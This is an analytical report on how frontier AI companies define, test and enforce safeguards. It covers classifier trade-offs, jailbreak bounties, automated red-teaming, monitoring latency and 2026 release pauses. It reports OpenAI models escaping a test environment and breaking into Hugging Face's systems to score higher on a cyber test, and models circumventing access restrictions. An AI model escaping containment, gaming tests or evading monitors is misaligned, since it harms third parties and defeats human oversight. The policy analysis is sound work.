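| Experts who want to develop highly dangerous new biological threats | OpenAI, 2025 | None specified; development halts |
| People with low to medium resources who want CBRN weapons | Google, 2026 | A tailored set, which may include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak repair, user verification and bug bounties |
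| Google's own employees | Google, 2026 | Background checks and access restrictions |

The safeguards are defined most clearly against misuse by novices and least clearly against misuse by expert teams. This gap was easier to defend in 2025, when companies did not think their models could help experts develop new weapons, than it is now that Anthropic has found trained scientists using its models for worrying research.

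### Broad blocking or fewer false refusals

Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose users send a million biology requests, and 100 of them would help an attacker. A classifier that blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones would block 95 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting might block 99 percent of the dangerous requests but 20 percent of the harmless ones, which would block four more dangerous requests and about 180,000 more harmless ones.

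Whether blocking those four requests justifies the stricter setting depends on who sends them. Answers to them would make little difference to a novice, who would already struggle under the looser setting, but could be enough for an expert team. Anthropic's original blocks on Fable 5, which covered almost all biology, make more sense if the threat is an expert team.

Cybersecurity has a similar conflict, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* gives the example of AI agents that find vulnerabilities before attackers do. A classifier that blocks vulnerability searches would also block these agents, leaving the software open to anyone who found the flaw by other means. Over-blocking can therefore increase risk in cybersecurity, whereas in biology it usually slows research, which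 also affects safety when it delays vaccines or treatments.

A company can use safeguards that fall between a full answer and a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's methods include interventions proportionate to the concern a classifier detects. For a borderline request, a model could give general information without practical detail, or the company could allow the answer and review the account later. These options reduce the harm of false alarms, but an attacker may be able to combine several partial answers.

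### General release or vetted access

Vetted access lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public while giving more help to people who need it. Companies can verify users' identities, offer several tiers of access, or release a model in stages. OpenAI's framework describes releasing a model to progressively wider groups and monitoring for abuse at each stage. Google allows an early release to a few trusted testers without its usual capability assessment if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

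Anthropic now builds this distinction into its products, with Fable 5.2 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations.

Vetting works best against lone novices, who usually have no laboratory, employer or research record to show, and less well against state programmes. An identity check could have confirmed that several of the scientists Anthropic banned in 2026 worked at or with real research institutions, but it could not have confirmed what their research was for. Trusted users therefore still need monitoring, and a company could limit each person's access to the subjects their work requires.

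Access controls can also fail in ordinary ways, as they did when contractors got unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The more people a programme admits, the more accounts an attacker can steal or exploit. A very small programme limits this risk but leaves out independent researchers, small companies and scientists in countries where the developer does not offer its models. They may have equally good reasons to use the model but fewer ways to prove them.

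### Hosted models and open weights

Almost every choice described so far depends on the developer hosting the model on computers it controls. A developer that publishes the weights loses the outer layers of safeguards, and users can undo the refusal training. Filtering the training data is then the most durable protection left.

Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 policy that passing the required red-teaming might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights, or for a hosted model that untrusted users can retrain without moderation. Anthropic did not ban open release outright, but an openly released model that needed ASL-3 protections would have had little chance of meeting the standard.

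OpenAI treats the release of a model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, even if it has already assessed the hosted model. The new tests should then account for what attackers could achieve by training the model themselves. Google leaves more room for judgement and can accept open release of a model past a threshold if it concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks. Those benefits include research and innovation that a hosted service might restrict, but Google cannot reverse the release if its estimate proves wrong.

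*Beyond the Binary* cites findings that well-meaning users can also bypass a model's safeguards by accident, often without current tests detecting it. Someone who retrains an open model for ordinary scientific work could therefore share a less safe version without knowing it.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, blocking a capability on a hosted model may delay a patient attacker by months. The delay still has value if governments and laboratories use it to improve their defences, and if some attackers give up or get caught.

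An impatient attacker can look for a weaker hosted model instead. In tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), safeguards varied greatly by company and type of risk. Google argues in its framework that some protections are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. This is a good argument for common standards but a weaker reason for any one company to relax its own safeguards, since each well-protected model still leaves attackers with fewer options.

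Governments have begun to treat open release as a separate problem. In November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned of "uncontrolled harms" from open-weight models in *Guardrails for growth*, and identified the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as one of several gaps.

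## Testing whether the safeguards are strong enough

No safeguard stops every dangerous request, so a company has to decide how much failure it can accept. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each require an argument that the remaining risk is low enough, with test results as part of the evidence, but their policies do not set a maximum failure rate.

### What each company has to show

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff make their case in a Safeguards Report, which covers the safeguards against each route to harm, how well they work, the remaining risk and any important limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or decide that the safeguards are too weak and propose stronger ones.

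The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already create, so whether the same safeguards are sufficient might change from year to year.

OpenAI suggests different measurements for different claims. To support a claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help, it might measure how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources. To support a claim that monitoring will catch them, it might measure how much harmful use the monitors detect, how many of their alerts are correct, and how long a known jailbreak takes to fix. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards or tests beyond those it already has. Reusing old results saves work, but a jailbreak that got mediocre answers from one model may get much better ones from its successor.

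Google judges external releases by whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", which it does not define. The same test applies to the safety case it requires at a Critical Capability Level. For example, staff might argue that the model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks make attackers unlikely to get past the safeguards. They may also consider how the model could improve after the assessment and what would happen if someone disabled its protections.

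Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 Risk Report depends on how often attackers can find a working universal jailbreak, and how quickly the company fixes each one. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. This prediction is more useful to outsiders than a description such as "sufficient" or "acceptable", because later events can prove it wrong.

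### From a test result to a level of risk

Suppose red-teamers need 40 hours to defeat a model's safeguards. To show whether the model is safe to release, a safety case also has to estimate how many people in the threat model would try to defeat them, how many would give up before 40 hours, and how much harm the rest could do.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards are strong enough. Red-teamers first attack the safeguards so that the developer can estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then enters this estimate into a quantitative model of uplift, which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage misuse. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so a new, easier jailbreak raises the estimated risk.

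This method lets a reviewer accept the red-team result but dispute the number of attackers. A developer can measure how much effort its testers needed, but it has to rely largely on expert judgement to estimate how many would-be attackers there are and how persistent they would be. The risk estimate can therefore be very uncertain even when the test result is precise.

Anthropic's February argument is similar but uses fewer numbers. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need sustained help, and concludes that few novices will get it if highly effective universal jailbreaks are rare and the company fixes them quickly.

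The evidence that such jailbreaks are rare was fairly good. Anthropic had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Its contractors had found none in private online spaces, although Anthropic admitted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. External red-teamers and participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report jailbreaks, did find some. Anthropic believed that most of these made the model's answers worse, but it had done only limited testing of this.

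The evidence on how quickly Anthropic fixed jailbreaks was weaker. It had fixed all but the most recent of these, but they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and it did not publish the times. Repair time matters a great deal under its own threat model, because a secret jailbreak that works for three months could support a whole project, while several that each last a day might be much less useful.

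In 2025, Anthropic described reviewing conversations after they took place as a possible way to identify jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discover them. By February it had given this less priority because the results had not been actionable enough. Its argument for the safeguards therefore relied more heavily on bounty participants and online searches, which could both miss a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret.

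### What Anthropic's classifier tests found

Anthropic has repeatedly invited people to attack its classifiers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes an early bounty, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers a public challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of a later design. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the results of another bounty.

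| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early bounty, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly 185 people, about 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak across 10 questions |
| Public challenge with eight levels | 339 people, more than 300,000 chat interactions | One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another with a borderline one |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | More than 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak across eight questions |
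| Bounty on a biology classifier | 430 hours over more than seven weeks | A severe jailbreak for one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others |

The first two results show how much a test's outcome can depend on who takes part. About 3,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but the public challenge produced one. The larger number of participants may explain the difference, or a single team may have been unusually skilled. The two tests may also have used different versions of the classifiers.

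The 95 percent block rate in VentureBeat's headline has a similar limitation because it averages many attempts. If the 5 percent that get through all use one method, an attacker who learns it might succeed nearly every time.

The later design is much cheaper to run. A small probe checks Claude's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this adds only about 1 percent to computing costs. The researchers put the cost at one-fortieth that of their baseline classifier. They also found this system the most robust of those they tested, judged by how often red-teamers found weaknesses and how soon they found the first one. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, said the investments behind it had "made headway" by January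 2026.

The new system refused about 0.05 percent of exchanges in real traffic. Most users would hardly notice this. But few people ask about biology, so a low average could hide a much higher refusal rate for biologists. The figure also does not show how many of the refused requests were harmless.

A finding of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the definition of "universal". *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got highly detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report described the most worrying jailbreaks as those that work on "the majority of questions within a domain". A jailbreak that got answers to six of the eight questions would not meet the study's definition, but it might give a real attacker most of what they needed.

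### Government testers and automated attacks

Two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have found universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the testers tailored some methods to the company's defences and built an automated system that produced one effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic used the findings to improve its safeguards.

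Anthropic now has its own automated red-teaming system, Anvil, which runs on Claude. 智东西 reports that Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had reported what appears to be the same result in October, adding that the system found the weaknesses within 48 hours and that Anthropic could bring forward a goal it had set for January 2027.

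Anvil also got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In a third area, it needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

These results weaken an important part of Anthropic's February argument. The company had been reassured that even fairly extensive red-teaming found few universal jailbreaks. If an automated system can find severe weaknesses in two days that people miss in seven weeks, a bounty that turns up few jailbreaks is much weaker evidence that a classifier is secure. But the biology comparisons measured how severe jailbreaks were, and a jailbreak that is severe on one question may fail on the next, so Anvil's success does not show that universal jailbreaks are common.

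Anvil should also improve Anthropic's safeguards, because the company can attack a classifier before release, fix the weaknesses it finds and attack it again without waiting weeks for human participants. Attackers could build similar systems, but they would risk a ban with every suspicious request. That risk is good protection against a system that needs 100,000 attempts, but it protects much less well if the system needs only a few hundred.

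### Measuring the cost of an attack

FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions, using jailbreak attempts in the chemical, biological and cyber domains. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

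When the cost of bypassing a safeguard is measured in dollars, it is easy to compare with the attacker's budget in a threat model. The attacker in the Carnegie Endowment's example has perhaps $50,000, so a safeguard that costs $300 to bypass would hardly matter. A developer with such a weak safeguard would find it hard to argue that the remaining risk is low unless it could show that the model is not dangerous enough to help the attacker, or that monitoring would catch the attacker in time.

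Identical tests also make companies easier to compare. Anthropic's own studies show whether its new classifiers are better than its old ones, but not whether they are better than OpenAI's. An outside tester can compare the two companies' classifiers, and has less reason than the developer to choose a test that the model will pass.

### How a test can mislead

#### The testers are not the attackers

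Anthropic's bounty has attracted more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The participants are probably better at jailbreaking than the novice in Anthropic's first threat model, so the bounty is a reasonably demanding test for that case. It is a less demanding test for the case of a state programme, which could spend far more than $45,000 on finding a jailbreak.

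If criminals or governments would pay more for jailbreaks than Anthropic's bounty does, the people best at finding them may never tell the company. Anthropic therefore looks for black markets in jailbreaks and regularly checks how many people take part in the bounty.

#### The questions are too narrow

Bounty participants have to get answers to eight harmful biological questions that the classifiers would normally block. A fixed list makes results comparable, and an automated system can judge whether the answers are informative. But Anthropic also trains its safeguards on participants' attempts, so the classifiers could improve more on these eight questions than on biology as a whole.

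The bounty can't reveal a dangerous subject that the classifiers overlook, because they already cover every question on the list. The toxin research that Anthropic reported in September 2026 exposed this kind of gap. Finding such gaps requires experts who question what the classifiers cover, and Anthropic says it consults such experts.

#### The results go out of date

A red-team result shows how one set of safeguards performed against the attack methods known at the time. Anthropic changes its classifiers often and generally runs a new bounty before introducing a significant change. It also runs targeted programmes for classifiers it hopes to launch, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Retesting when classifiers change addresses only part of the problem, because attackers' tools can improve while the classifiers stay the same.

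How a company rates jailbreaks can also change the results over time. SecurityBrief UK describes a draft scale that Anthropic developed with partners for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or money a harmful task requires. Helping someone find a software flaw before its public disclosure would be serious, but the same help would add nothing once ordinary scanners can detect the flaw.

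This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes results harder to compare between years. As attack tools spread, the same jailbreak could be rated less severe even though the model's safeguards had not improved. A company could then report fewer severe jailbreaks while the world became more dangerous.

#### The safeguard is not switched on everywhere

Red-teamers normally attack a model with its safeguards running, so their results don't cover parts of the product where those safeguards are missing. Contractor traffic ran without Anthropic's biological classifiers for 11 months, a total of 133 million chats, according to The Next Web.

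In February, before it disclosed this gap, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions, it would consider this worse than a period when universal jailbreaks were available. The gap lasted eleven months, far longer than one day in every five to ten, though it affected contractors and not the general public.

To check for uneven coverage, Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud platforms that offer its models, and confirmed that all three blocked the same content. The contractor gap lasted for months despite these checks. A safety case therefore needs a complete list of the places where people can use the model, as well as evidence that the classifier works.

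### How much is enough

The main criticism of these standards is that a company can satisfy them without saying how sure it has to be that its safeguards are strong enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that "sufficiently minimize" would be an adequate standard for any dangerous capability. The phrase gives the goal but does not help a reader decide whether particular safeguards meet it.

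The post also questions one kind of evidence OpenAI suggests using, the number of jailbreaks seen in earlier releases. A low number might be reassuring if a catastrophe required a hundred different groups to misuse the model. It would be much less reassuring if one sophisticated team were enough, since that team might be one of the few that succeed in jailbreaking it. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on the threat model, and a single pass mark for all risks would make little sense.

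The companies say measurement is too immature for fixed standards. OpenAI presents its tests as examples and notes that many of the techniques need more research. Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic combines bounties, outside testing and searches for public jailbreaks so its conclusion does not depend on any one of them.

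There is a good case for this flexibility. Suppose the industry had agreed in January 2026 that a classifier was strong enough if it survived 1,500 hours of human red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* would have met that standard. By November, Anvil's results had made hours of human effort look like a poor measure of security, but companies might still have been using that measure because the rules required it.

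Combining evidence also has limits, because several tests can share the same blind spot, as when bounty participants and automated systems work from the same list of questions. A company can also give more weight to results that favour release. Google's reference to innovation makes this harder to detect, because a reader can't tell whether the company considered the risk low or thought the benefits justified a higher risk.

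FAR.AI has proposed a shared minimum standard for safeguards, made up only of defences that some developers already use in their products. This would make it hard for a company with weak safeguards to claim that stronger ones are impractical. It would not show that the remaining risk is acceptable, since even the best defences in use might be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

Companies could be more specific without agreeing on a permanent standard. Anthropic's prediction about how often jailbreaks would be available was uncertain, but readers could compare it with later events. OpenAI's staff already have to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. If OpenAI published those thresholds before each release, outsiders could check the results against them. Publishing a required detection rate or repair time would give attackers little help.

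## Holding back training or release until safeguards are ready

When a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, an if-then rule requires the developer to wait. This rule was easy to follow while models were far below the highest thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply it to Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it was holding back new models and delaying the training of another, although its policy no longer committed it to pausing.

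### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI slowed its work that summer for two reasons. The first was a July incident, unrelated to Astra, in which other OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

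The models were running without the production safeguards that OpenAI applies to the versions customers use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that this was part of the testing procedure. Testers often switch safeguards off to measure a model's full capabilities, so they depend on the test environment to contain it. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

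OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the production safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is somewhat reassuring about the products OpenAI sells, but less so about future tests, because testers will still need to run models without those safeguards.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which interrupted some of Astra's training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

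The threshold did not cause this pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said by 30 July that the incident forced the company to pause training, but OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August.

### From suspicion to release in 27 days

After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra was able to attack many well-defended systems without human help (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

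On 18 August, OpenAI described new rules for its wider research. Any work that ran code written by a model now needed stronger isolation, and a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The strictest rules applied to Astra and all other cyber-related work. Much of the work on Astra was still paused because OpenAI had not moved it to the new environments. Safety and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, moved first.

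OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

The incident and the threshold finding led to different restrictions, although some had more than one cause.

| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | When it resumed |
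|---|---|---|
| Advanced models that could run code or use the internet in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher standards after the incident, the Astra finding and rapid research progress | 28 August |
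| Work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical | When each type of work met the rules |
| Astra's release | Astra might be Critical | 3 September |
| General access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions | Astra was Critical | Restricted at release |

On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That description fits the safeguards better than it fits the two-week pause, because the Astra finding had by then led to additional requirements.

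### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

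Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These results are closer to the Critical definition than the benchmark scores are, because Astra had to discover the flaws itself.

The published evidence is still narrower than the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have tested others without naming them, which would be sensible if the systems' makers had not yet fixed the flaws. If OpenAI did overrate Astra, that was the safer mistake because it led to stronger safeguards.

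### What OpenAI required before internal use and before release

OpenAI identified two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could ask it to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger exists during development as well as after release, so keeping Astra away from customers would not have been enough.

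| Danger | Protections during development and internal use | Protections at release |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people use the model | Encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies | Refusal training, classifiers, later detection of abuse, stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts, limited access to advanced cyber functions |
| The model acts without authorisation | Isolated environments, restricted networks, monitoring of all tool use, alignment tests before internal use, an initial period of restricted use | Alignment training and monitoring that can stop a task |

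OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the alignment tests before internal use as "blocking", meaning that they could prevent staff from using a model. OpenAI then restricted each Astra model for an initial period before making it widely available to employees as a coding agent. These steps can hold a model back between training and release, which answers part of METR's criticism that companies test too late to prevent harm from internal use.

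#### Refusing malicious users

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent.

The figures are hard to translate into everyday risk. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak tests attack the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the released product, so an attacker should find the full system harder to defeat. But OpenAI's standard set of jailbreak prompts was designed to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse in comparison. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra's results on them probably reflect more than practice on familiar attacks.

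An attacker who keeps trying may succeed even when the failure rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, five attempts would have a 36 percent chance of at least one success. For five attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be 93 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also needs classifiers and action against suspicious accounts.

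An attacker who isn't a user could put malicious instructions on a web page and wait for someone else's agent to read them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 such attempts would succeed at 8.5 percent for Astra with safeguards and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Preventing unauthorised actions

OpenAI tested whether Astra might repeat the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest problems from the cybersecurity test involved in that incident. It added easier targets in the surrounding test system that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets 55.4 percent of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately. Both models ran without their cyber safeguards.

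OpenAI cautions that a score of zero on this test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Another test supports that caution: during simulated office work, Astra tried to get around access restrictions 19 percent of the time when it met them, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is a clear improvement, but a more capable model may do more damage each time it misbehaves. If Astra misbehaved half as often but each failure caused three times the harm, total expected harm would rise by 50 percent.

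#### Monitoring

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every internal use of Astra with tools.

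Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass possible problems to slower, more capable automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

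A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system first identifies a problem. A capable agent can do a lot in that time, so the isolated environment still has to contain it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing a task needs, although the amount varies widely. This is a substantial recurring expense. OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use for outside customers.

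#### Limiting access

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders greater access. OpenAI measured Astra's cyber abilities with this greater access, so the results exceed what an ordinary user could get from the model.

The restrictions also make work harder for people who protect software. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would cause more difficulty at launch than it ultimately intended, and that monitoring might interrupt harmless work unrelated to cybersecurity. Defenders outside the programme may have only a weaker tool. But wider access would have been difficult to reverse if an attacker had used Astra to find a serious flaw in the first few days.

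### Anthropic's pauses in November

In August, Anthropic did not think it needed to pause as OpenAI had, because it believed its existing protections prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But on 30 November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays.

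Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in Amodei's words, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing products remained available.

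In the other main delay, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first major stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The pretraining delay and the release pause are separate decisions, though some news reports treated them as a single six-week pause on a release. Only the pretraining delay has a minimum length. The release pause lasts until Anthropic considers its classifiers good enough, which could take more or less than six weeks.

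Anthropic also moved staff to support the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers make the delay more credible, because six extra weeks would achieve little if these employees spent them preparing a stronger model.

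#### Whether Anthropic's policy required the pauses

Anthropic's policy did not require the pretraining delay. The company had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued then that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

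The release pause is closer to what is in the policy. Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers for any model that can significantly help people obtain known chemical or biological weapons, and releasing such a model with inadequate classifiers would be hard to reconcile with that plan. But the policy does not make release conditional on having adequate safeguards, and Amodei presented this pause as voluntary too.

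#### How much difference the delay makes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A six-week delay to pretraining can set back Anthropic's overall development by only a few days because the company did not stop its other research. Staff can still use existing models, run smaller experiments and improve their methods, so they may recover much of the lost time once pretraining begins.

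Anthropic's other experiment, which might matter more, is a plan to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Lifland's group predicts that continuing these waits as AI took over more of its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The group estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law would delay it by about two months, but considers these estimates highly uncertain.

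Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic might lose much of its lead in six weeks while dangerous capabilities arrived at most a few days later. Lifland's estimate leaves out the main benefit Anthropic hoped for. If the company used the time to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal its weights, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

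### Whether a threshold stops work

Astra shows that a threshold can change what a company does before anyone has proved that a model crossed it. Within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI required more monitoring and paused work that did not meet the new rules. It also delayed the release. A company without a stated threshold might have spent those weeks debating whether the results were serious enough to justify these steps.

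But OpenAI continued the training and tests of Astra that met its new security rules. Its 2025 framework committed it to halting development of a Critical model until it had worked out the necessary safeguards. OpenAI could argue that this commitment did not apply before 1 September, because until then it had been unable to rule out that Astra was Critical but had not confirmed it. By the time it did, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so on this reading the commitment never required a halt.

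Anthropic's 2025 "cannot rule out" rule would have made this argument harder to make, because the uncertainty alone would have triggered the stronger safeguards. Without such a rule, a company has a reason to delay confirming that a model has crossed a threshold until its safeguards are ready. Nothing suggests that OpenAI deliberately delayed the designation, and it announced its suspicion promptly. Still, a clearer commitment would specify what must stop while a company is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold.

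The Hugging Face incident is a harder case for thresholds. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time, and Astra was not involved, so the models that broke into another company's systems were below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI's rule for models rated High in cybersecurity covered misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, but the incident happened during a test. Either the threshold was too high to prevent this harm, or the protections below it were too weak.

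The incident also stopped some work sooner and more completely than the threshold did. It led to the two-week training pause, while the Astra finding added restrictions at a company already changing its security. Neither an incident nor a threshold required Anthropic's pauses. A company's leaders may therefore stop work because something has gone wrong or because they are worried, whether or not a policy requires it.

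Nobody can plan around one-off decisions to slow down. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A threshold can make a pause more predictable if the policy also specifies what must stop and what would allow it to restart.

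### When a company judges its own readiness

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and then judged them sufficient. It consulted outsiders but made the final decision itself. Its announcements of 7 and 18 August described the protections it was adding but gave no refusal rate or other score that Astra had to reach. When OpenAI published the 91.5 percent figure on 1 September, readers could see that Astra had improved but could not check whether it had met a standard set beforehand.

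Readiness is partly a question of how much risk to accept. Two reasonable people could disagree about releasing Astra based on the same results. One might point to the large fall in successful jailbreaks, and the other to the 8.5 percent that remained. The company gains revenue by releasing Astra, while much of the remaining risk falls on other people.

Self-assessment has some value, especially when a company acts on a bad result. Anthropic found its own classifiers inadequate and postponed planned launches, which is some evidence that a company can reach an inconvenient conclusion about itself. OpenAI also said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

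It is harder to tell how reliable these judgements are. In August, Anthropic thought that its protections made a pause unnecessary, but by late November it wanted higher standards before training another model. Its models may have become more dangerous in the meantime, or it may have been too confident in August. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what standard it applied each time. The same problem will arise in January, because "satisfied" could mean almost any level of progress.

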